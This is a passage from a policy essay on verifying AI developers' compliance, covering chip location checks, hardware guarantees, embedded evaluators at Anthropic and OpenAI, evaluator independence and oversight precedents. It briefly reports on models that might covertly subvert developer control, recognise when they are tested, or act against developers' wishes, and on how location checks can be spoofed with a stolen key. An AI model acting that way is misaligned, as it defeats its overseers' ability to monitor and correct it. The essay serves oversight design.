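Another reader pointed out that the deterrence argument assumes a human cheat. A misaligned AI system might not care whether anyone caught it later.

### Chip location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is roughly where the developer's inventory lists it. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

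A developer can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't make the chip seem closer by speeding up the signal. It could still fake a nearby location by stealing the chip's key and using it in another machine near the server. Location checks therefore share attestation's main weakness, which is that they depend on the key staying secret.

Location checks based on reply times are imprecise because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. A check could detect a chip's move from Virginia to Singapore, but probably not a move to the building next door. A chip that never replies may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or switched off. Even a successful check doesn't show what the chip is running.

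Simple versions could be ready soon because they need little more than software and a signing key in the chip. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. For the invented developer, these checks would mainly help by regularly and automatically confirming that chips haven't left the declared region, which would supplement site visits.

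### Chips that enforce rules

Location checks and attestation only produce evidence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could also stop a chip from breaking a rule. In this proposal, each AI chip has a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. For instance, it might stop a training run that had reached an agreed limit.

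Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that existing commercial security designs would often be too weak for agreements between states. They want representatives of each major bloc to watch production, and independent testers to check every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also test about one in a thousand finished devices much more thoroughly, including by imaging the chip in detail.

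If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, that random sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100, the chance would be below 10%. Those odds might be acceptable for a rule about large training runs, which need many chips. They would be much riskier for protecting a model's weights because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, a thief may need to compromise only one device.

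They think a basic version of the system could expand fairly quickly, but very high assurance would take longer. The hypothetical developer couldn't add the feature to its 100,000 existing chips through a software update alone. New AI hardware takes years to develop, as Cankaya notes, and governments would still have to register and monitor older chips. Attestation and location checks are much closer to use.

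The ability to stop a chip also creates a danger, because a government or manufacturer that controlled the guarantee processor might be able to disable a customer's data centre during a trade dispute or war. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, one bloc exploits a hidden flaw in the operating licence (the permission a chip needs to keep working) to restrict another's chips.

Simpler features also raise this worry among customers. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

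One of Aarne and Petrie's answers is to use two guarantee processors, made by different blocs, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. A secret flaw in one processor could then not produce a false report by itself. But either bloc could lock the other's chips by building a processor that disagreed on command.

Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring several parties to approve any change in the rules, with a basic set of rules to fall back on. A more limited option is hardware that can report violations but cannot stop the chip. The verifier would then have to respond to violations by other means, but no foreign government could use the feature to switch off a customer's chips.

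## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A verifier can learn from chips and logs that a job ran, when it ran and with which model, but has to talk to people to find out why an engineer started it and what the engineer did with the result. An embedded evaluator can do this while they still remember. Anthropic expects such evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

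"Employee-like access" can mean many things, so the developer and the evaluator have to settle four points:

- what the evaluator can see, and whether they search the company's systems themselves or receive files that staff have picked out
- whom they can ask, and whether the company learns of the conversation
- what they can run, such as their own tests on an unreleased model
- what they can publish, and who can remove parts of it

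More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set demanding conditions on all four in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have access to the same systems, data and tools that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees. Evaluators would publish their findings and evidence. The company could remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

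### Testers, auditors and whistleblowers

A pre-release tester usually gets a finished model shortly before the public does. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late and too narrow. It points out that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo adds that testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A pre-release test also can't check the invented developer's 14-day rule, which concerns how the developer used the model.

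Financial auditors check a company's own records against detailed accounting standards that other auditors also use. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Two evaluators could therefore examine the same developer and produce reports that nobody can compare. Auditors also do much of their work after the period they are checking, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

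A whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing without the company's permission, often at some risk to their job. They may know about a breach that colleagues have hidden from visitors, but they see only their own part of the company. An embedded evaluator can search more widely, with the company's permission, but everybody knows who the evaluator is and can prepare. The two can help each other if the terms of access let a worried employee approach the evaluator in confidence.

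### METR's work at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings, so it controls how much of the confidential evidence the public sees.

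METR is one of several evaluators there. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic has also held early discussions with Hugging Face.

The fullest public account of this kind of work comes from a METR assessment that started two months before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or some 27 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

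The evaluators held about 15 interviews and received a great deal of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that data, which includes measurements from pretraining and later training, the compute used for each, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes. Anthropic provided the data, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and an evaluator who relies on supplied data can't be sure that it is complete.

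In the assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. It concluded that on well-specified tasks they were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index combining many test scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

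### Comparing private and public versions

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

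METR calculated the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private version and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". Both descriptions are true of 1.97, so a check for false statements would have missed the problem, and METR could see it only because it had both versions.

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

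### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some merit, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would speed up other developers. However, a less honest developer could give the same reason for removing evidence of a breach.

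METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended on that material. Its report therefore includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR states that this table, or a description elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can see where evidence is missing and which conclusions rest partly on METR's word. Where the report gives no warning, they have METR's assurance that nothing important was removed. Some entries are vague because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted removed.

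The redacted evidence mattered more to METR than the published evidence did, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. The redaction statement therefore supports a weaker reading than that of Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI and took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it could publish.

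Outsiders can still check some conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and had not read the unredacted report, compared the public estimate with Anthropic's published policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already met this definition, although the company had just told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. Outsiders cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

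Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated in the report that, apart from what it noted there, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the November assessment came closer to commercial secrets, as would a check of most pacing rules.

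### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each has a separate task:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
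| Goodfire | Problems in training runs | Its own software for analysing the inside of a model |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

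METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring in a second assessment. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

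The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

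Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. With Apollo, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

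A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an engineer's mistaken remark published as a finding. But it also lets OpenAI control whether Apollo can publish facts that only employees know, and evaluators are often looking for those facts.

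### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR that the November terms fall far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees would learn much of what is going on.

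Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to report a breach confidentially would probably hesitate to go to Apollo.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

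The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which agreed to the terms, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. The terms may well suit the narrow questions the assessors have taken on, but a verifier checking a pacing rule would need much more freedom to follow a lead from one team to another.

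### Testing a specific claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify particular safety claims made by the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that it thinks every developer must be able to make, using "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

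1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that led towards it.

An evaluator asked only to assess safety in general can always find something reassuring to write. To test a specific claim, the evaluator and the company have to agree beforehand on what would count against it. The third claim, for example, fails if the evaluator finds a single attempt. No search can prove it completely, so the evaluator also has to report how much of the model's internal use they examined.

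The invented developer's 14-day rule yields a claim of the same form: "The new model did no capabilities research in the 14 days after its training finished." An evaluator would begin with the records:

| Record | Supports the claim | Refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Last entries for the training run, and the timestamped commitment to the final weights | Both match the declared finish | Training continued afterwards under another job name |
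| List of people and programs able to use the new model | Only safety testers and customer services before day 15 | A capabilities team used its access on day three |
| Job database and hashes of loaded models | Every capabilities job used an older model | One such job, or an agent it launched, used the new model or an altered copy |
| Transcripts of the new model's work | Test questions and customer requests | Ideas for better training methods that soon appear in research code |
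| Staff messages and experiment plans | Plans that rely on older models | A message passing on the new model's advice |
| Requests for exceptions | None, or refusals | An approval |

The evaluator would then interview:

- the engineer who ran the last stage of training, about any later changes to the weights
- the staff who manage the chips, about ways to run a model without a log entry
- the safety testers, about who received their results
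- researchers from the capabilities teams, about which model they used each day

The evaluator should choose whom to interview, using the developer's records. Suppose that five of the developer's 200 researchers know of a breach. Fifteen random interviews, about as many as METR held at Anthropic, would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of the five. If the developer draws up the list, the chance could be zero. But if the logs show that eight people used the new model in the first week, the evaluator can interview all eight.

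### Purpose and unlogged work

The interviews matter most when every record is accurate. Suppose the job database lists 3,000 chip-hours on day five for a safety test of the new model. The code shows that the test measured whether the model could suggest better training methods. This is a legitimate test, because such a model might speed up AI research dangerously. The evaluator asks the tester where the results went and learns that a colleague on another team had wanted to see the best suggestions. A message from the same day shows that the tester sent them, and a training plan from day nine includes two of them.

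The developer has broken the rule, although the safety test was allowed and nobody falsified an entry. No chip recorded the breach, because a person carried the ideas from one project to the other. An evaluator can also find evidence that clears a developer. For example, if the colleague has notes showing that they thought of both ideas a month earlier, the suspicious message is probably harmless.

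Terms like OpenAI's could keep this finding from the public. Under Apollo's rule on conversations, the evaluator couldn't publish the tester's account unless the developer confirmed it or the message and the plan independently established it. An evaluator without access to staff messages might never find that independent evidence. Under Transluce's rule on internal models, the evaluator couldn't publish the result at all while the new model was unreleased.

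### Sealed notes for a later verifier

If a regulator reopens the case two years later, the tester may have left and the developer may have deleted the messages. The evaluator's public report would give a conclusion but redact the evidence, so the regulator could not use the report to check the conclusion. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wanted repeatable tests as well as access. Nobody can repeat an interview, but the evaluator can keep a good record of it.

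Evaluators should therefore keep dated notes of what they asked, whom they interviewed, which searches they ran, what they found and which requests the developer refused. They can commit to these notes the same way a developer commits to its log, by sending a salted hash to an outside timestamping service every evening. An evaluator could also print the hash of the unredacted report in the public version, so that a court or regulator could confirm that its copy of the unredacted report matches.

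The notes need safe storage. Transluce's plan to give its full findings to the board's safety committee would preserve one copy, but a later verifier would have to get it from an organisation with an interest in the outcome. An encrypted copy could instead stay on the developer's premises while the evaluator holds the key. The developer then couldn't read the notes or alter them undetected, and a thief would need both the copy and the key. The developer could still destroy its copy, so a neutral custodian should hold a second one, under an agreement that states who may open it and when. Employees should know about this arrangement before they speak, since some will say less if a regulator might later read their words.

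## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator with good access and careful notes may still go easy on the developer. The usual protection is to choose someone independent, but that word covers several arrangements, and an evaluator can have some without the others. A verifier can check most of them from contracts, accounts and signed declarations:

- who appoints the evaluator, and from what shortlist
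- who pays, and whether the amount depends on the findings
- who can dismiss the evaluator or cut off access, and on what grounds
- who controls the final report
- what other business, shares, friendships or family ties connect the two sides
- whom the evaluator may warn without the developer's permission

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on how auditors are appointed and paid comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

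Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than a proper one would have cost. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The researchers then ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

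- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

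At that rate, if an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance that a college would re-check at least one of them.

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false passes, where the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit but the repeat reading put it above. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

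A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could use a bribe to cancel out the effect of an auditor's higher pay if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants still chose them, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

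### Applying the design to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their compute, and it could pay every evaluator the same rate for the same work.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Anthropic and OpenAI have named six evaluators between them, most with different specialities. If only two groups could assess biological risk, a regulator that barred one for leniency would have nobody to check the other. The number of evaluators may grow, especially once Illinois starts requiring annual independent audits of large developers in 2028. Until then, random assignment could at least decide which of two qualified groups leads an assessment and which re-checks it.

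Re-checking pollution measurements works well because there is a standard test, so two honest laboratories should get similar readings. But evaluators could easily disagree about how much AI has sped up a developer's research, even if they are honest, and paying them to agree would encourage them to copy each other. A second team could still re-check facts such as how many chips are in a building, when a training run ended or which model produced a logged answer.

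Publishing the evidence behind an evaluator's judgements can help secure its independence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this lets outside scientists see which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. The standard of publishing the evidence also applies to Cotra's own employer, METR. It is hard to meet when the developer redacts most of the key evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

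The fall in emissions also required a regulator that could fine or close a plant. A truthful report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Bank examiners

Bank supervision, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, does come with that power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stations examiners at the largest national banks in the United States. The examiners can demand records and question employees, and the agency can fine a bank, order changes and remove executives. Banks fund the OCC through fees, but a bank can't choose its examiners or withhold payment because it dislikes one. The OCC generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank every five years, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency.

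There is good evidence that supervision helps. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared similar American banks that got different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks that received more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

But in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades in London, even though the OCC had about 65 examiners with full legal powers at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the trading unit out of its regular reports, and that the OCC had been slow to notice the gap.

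Bank supervisors can grow too close to the banks they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to review its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described a culture of deference to banks, and one employee recalled seeing colleagues adopt the bank's point of view within three weeks.

### Nuclear resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two per site. Its regulations come close to a legal definition of employee-like access. A plant must give resident inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and inspectors can speak privately with workers about radiation safety. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. (In Gujarat, plants knew the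 date of each audit under both systems, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day.)

Congress sets the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the industry repays most of it through compulsory fees. The agency can fine a plant or order it to shut down. It bars its staff from owning shares in many nuclear companies. It also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site, to keep them from becoming too attached to a plant. The drawback of rotation is that a new inspector needs time to learn the plant.

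In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not ready for a flood as high as its design assumed. The owner disputed the finding but improved the plant's flood defences. When the Missouri River surrounded the plant in June 2011, the water did not disable its vital safety equipment.

Things went much worse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. NRC inspectors had known about some of the warning signs but had not recognised their significance. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had also let the plant postpone a safety inspection by more than six weeks, largely to spare the owner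 the cost. The owner had no say in the inspectors' pay or careers, but its finances still influenced the agency's decision.

### Corporate monitors

A corporate monitor is an outsider, often a former judge or prosecutor, whom a company accepts in a settlement or a court imposes as part of a sentence. The settlement or court order defines what the monitor can see. The company pays the monitor but can't dismiss them on its own, and it risks prosecution or a harsher sentence if it refuses to cooperate.

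Prosecutors usually choose a monitor from a shortlist that the company submits. Choosing without a shortlist has also caused trouble. In 2007 the prosecutor Chris Christie picked a former boss, John Ashcroft, to monitor Zimmer, which expected the work to cost it $28 million to $52 million. The Justice Department wrote rules for selecting monitors the next year.

A monitor backed by a prosecutor can have a lot of influence. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb accepted Frederick Lacey, a former federal judge, as its monitor after an accounting scandal. In September 2006 Lacey urged the board to dismiss the chief executive over the company's handling of a patent settlement, and the board did so the same day.

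The utility PG&E had a court-appointed monitor for most of its five years on probation, which began in 2017 after a fatal gas explosion. During the probation, its equipment started the Camp Fire, and it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. William Alsup, the supervising judge, wrote at the end of the probation that PG&E had "gone on a crime spree". The monitor had reported serious failings in the company's fire-prevention work, but a monitor can only report and recommend.

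The three precedents differ from METR's current arrangement with Anthropic in several ways:

| | Bank examiner | Nuclear inspector | Corporate monitor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Government | Government | Prosecutor or court, often from the company's shortlist | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Plants, through compulsory fees | The company | Donors, while developers supply access and free use of models |
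| Who can end it | Government | Government | Prosecutor or court | Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Who sees the report | Mostly the regulator and the bank | Mostly public | Mostly the prosecutor or court, and the company | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

Four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Some of the essay's premises are stronger than others.

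The best-documented concern about evaluator independence is METR's social ties to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

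The ties have not kept METR from criticising Anthropic in public. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It had also publicly criticised the August report in November. These criticisms are evidence against simple capture, but they can't reveal questions METR may have avoided because of its ties. Staff with close friends or partners at Anthropic should still stay off assessments of the company.

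Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence because developers give it free tokens (use of their models). METR states that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and Gyges thinks the ones METR receives could be worth millions of dollars.

The argument about donors is less direct. The main donors to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and METR later received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR all along. The $10 million is also small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced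 in August, but this is reassuring only if the other donors have no stake in Anthropic.

A small team may be enough to check a narrow claim, such as compliance with the invented developer's 14-day rule, if it chooses what to examine. Gyges argues that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, because METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. That is true if METR's job is to oversee the whole company. But the OCC had 65 examiners at JPMorgan for about 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000. METR's team of six would match that ratio at a company of 24,000.

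The revocable access looks like the strongest objection, because it would apply even to a large evaluator with no friends at the company, though Gyges lists it last and suggests it may matter least. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges says Anthropic could at least have given a real auditor legally enforceable powers of oversight.

The terms have improved, at least on publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that an earlier agreement let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic removed nothing. The October terms include no such veto. METR also acknowledged that the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report* "was not designed to provide robust accountability", even though METR did not need the companies'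 approval to publish that report.

Gyges's premises show that METR's access should not count as equivalent to bank supervision until a law requires embedded evaluators. They don't establish Gyges's further accusation that Amodei is trying to sabotage real oversight, and Amodei has asked for such a law.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two days after Gyges's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter set minimum conditions that would address several of these objections. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds, and evaluators should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Each company should give access to several evaluators and let them voice their disagreements. Evaluators should also be able to give the board prompt, unfiltered reports. They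 should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that they won't lose their funding over an unflattering report.

METR appears to meet the conditions on ownership and payment. Independence is harder to establish for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because it appears to have significant other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Anthropic's own criteria also exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that relies on free tokens for its daily engineering work arguably has some operational dependence.

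The letter lets the company choose its own evaluator and sets no rule on who can end the arrangement. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters a great deal. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the findings may expect a lenient report to help them get hired again next year.

### Contract terms that are costly to revoke

A private contract can't give an evaluator the power to fine a developer, and it can't stop a company that is willing to pay for breaking it. It can make a breach expensive and public. The invented developer could sign these terms today:

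1. **Payment in advance.** The developer puts three years' budget, say $30 million, into a trust that it doesn't control. If it ends the access early, it loses the unspent money. The evaluator buys its tokens from this budget at the normal price.
2. **Outside appointment.** The trustee chooses the evaluator from a list of qualified groups, by lot where there are enough of them. A second group re-checks a random fifth of the factual findings.
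3. **Dismissal only for cause.** The contract lists the grounds, such as a serious security breach. An arbitrator decides whether they apply, and access continues in the meantime unless the arbitrator suspends it.
4. **A deadline for redactions.** The developer has 30 days to request them, on listed grounds only. An outside lawyer with access to the full report settles disputes.
5. **Freedom to warn.** The evaluator can contact the board or a named regulator at any time without permission, and the developer gives up the right to sue over warnings made in good faith.
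6. **Limits on personal ties.** Evaluators declare their investments and close relationships every year, stay off projects where they have a conflict, and can't take a job at the developer for a year after leaving. The lead evaluator changes every two or three years.
7. **A public exit.** If the arrangement ends early, both sides publish their reasons within four business days.

Financial auditing already has a version of the last term. When a listed American company drops its auditor, it must disclose this within four business days and report certain recent disagreements. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, a developer could no longer remove its evaluators quietly and describe the change as routine.

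The $30 million would probably deter a large developer least, because a company with a computing bill like Anthropic's could easily afford to lose it. The developer could make ending the evaluator's access more expensive by writing that access into its loan agreements and largest customer contracts. If it then ended that access without cause, lenders could demand early repayment and customers could leave without a penalty.

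## Board observers and board safety committees

An evaluator's right to warn the board achieves little unless somebody there has to consider the warning and keep a record of it. A developer can arrange this with a board observer, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote, or a board safety committee, a small group of directors who oversee safety for the full board. Their roles differ from those of an ordinary director and an embedded evaluator:

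| | Sees | Can do | Must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | Meetings and papers, as a contract allows | Ask questions, and warn outsiders if the contract permits | Usually whoever appointed them |
| Voting director | Board papers, with a legal right to inspect company records | Vote, including to dismiss the chief executive | The company and its shareholders |
| Safety committee | Reports from staff, auditors and evaluators | Whatever the board delegates, such as blocking a release | The same as other directors |
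| Embedded evaluator | Staff, systems and models, as a contract allows | Test claims and report the results | The terms of the assessment |

### What an observer may see and hear

Observers are common in start-ups, where an investor may want to follow the business without taking on a director's legal duties. The National Venture Capital Association, an American industry group, publishes a model clause under which the observer receives all the notices, papers and minutes that directors receive and must keep them confidential. The company can withhold papers or ask the observer to leave a meeting if access could endanger legal privilege, reveal trade secrets or create a conflict of interest.

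The trade-secret exception would prevent a safety observer from doing the job, because a developer's training methods, compute plans and unreleased models are all trade secrets. The contract should drop that exception and rely on confidentiality instead, though it could perhaps list a few technical details that the board papers may leave out.

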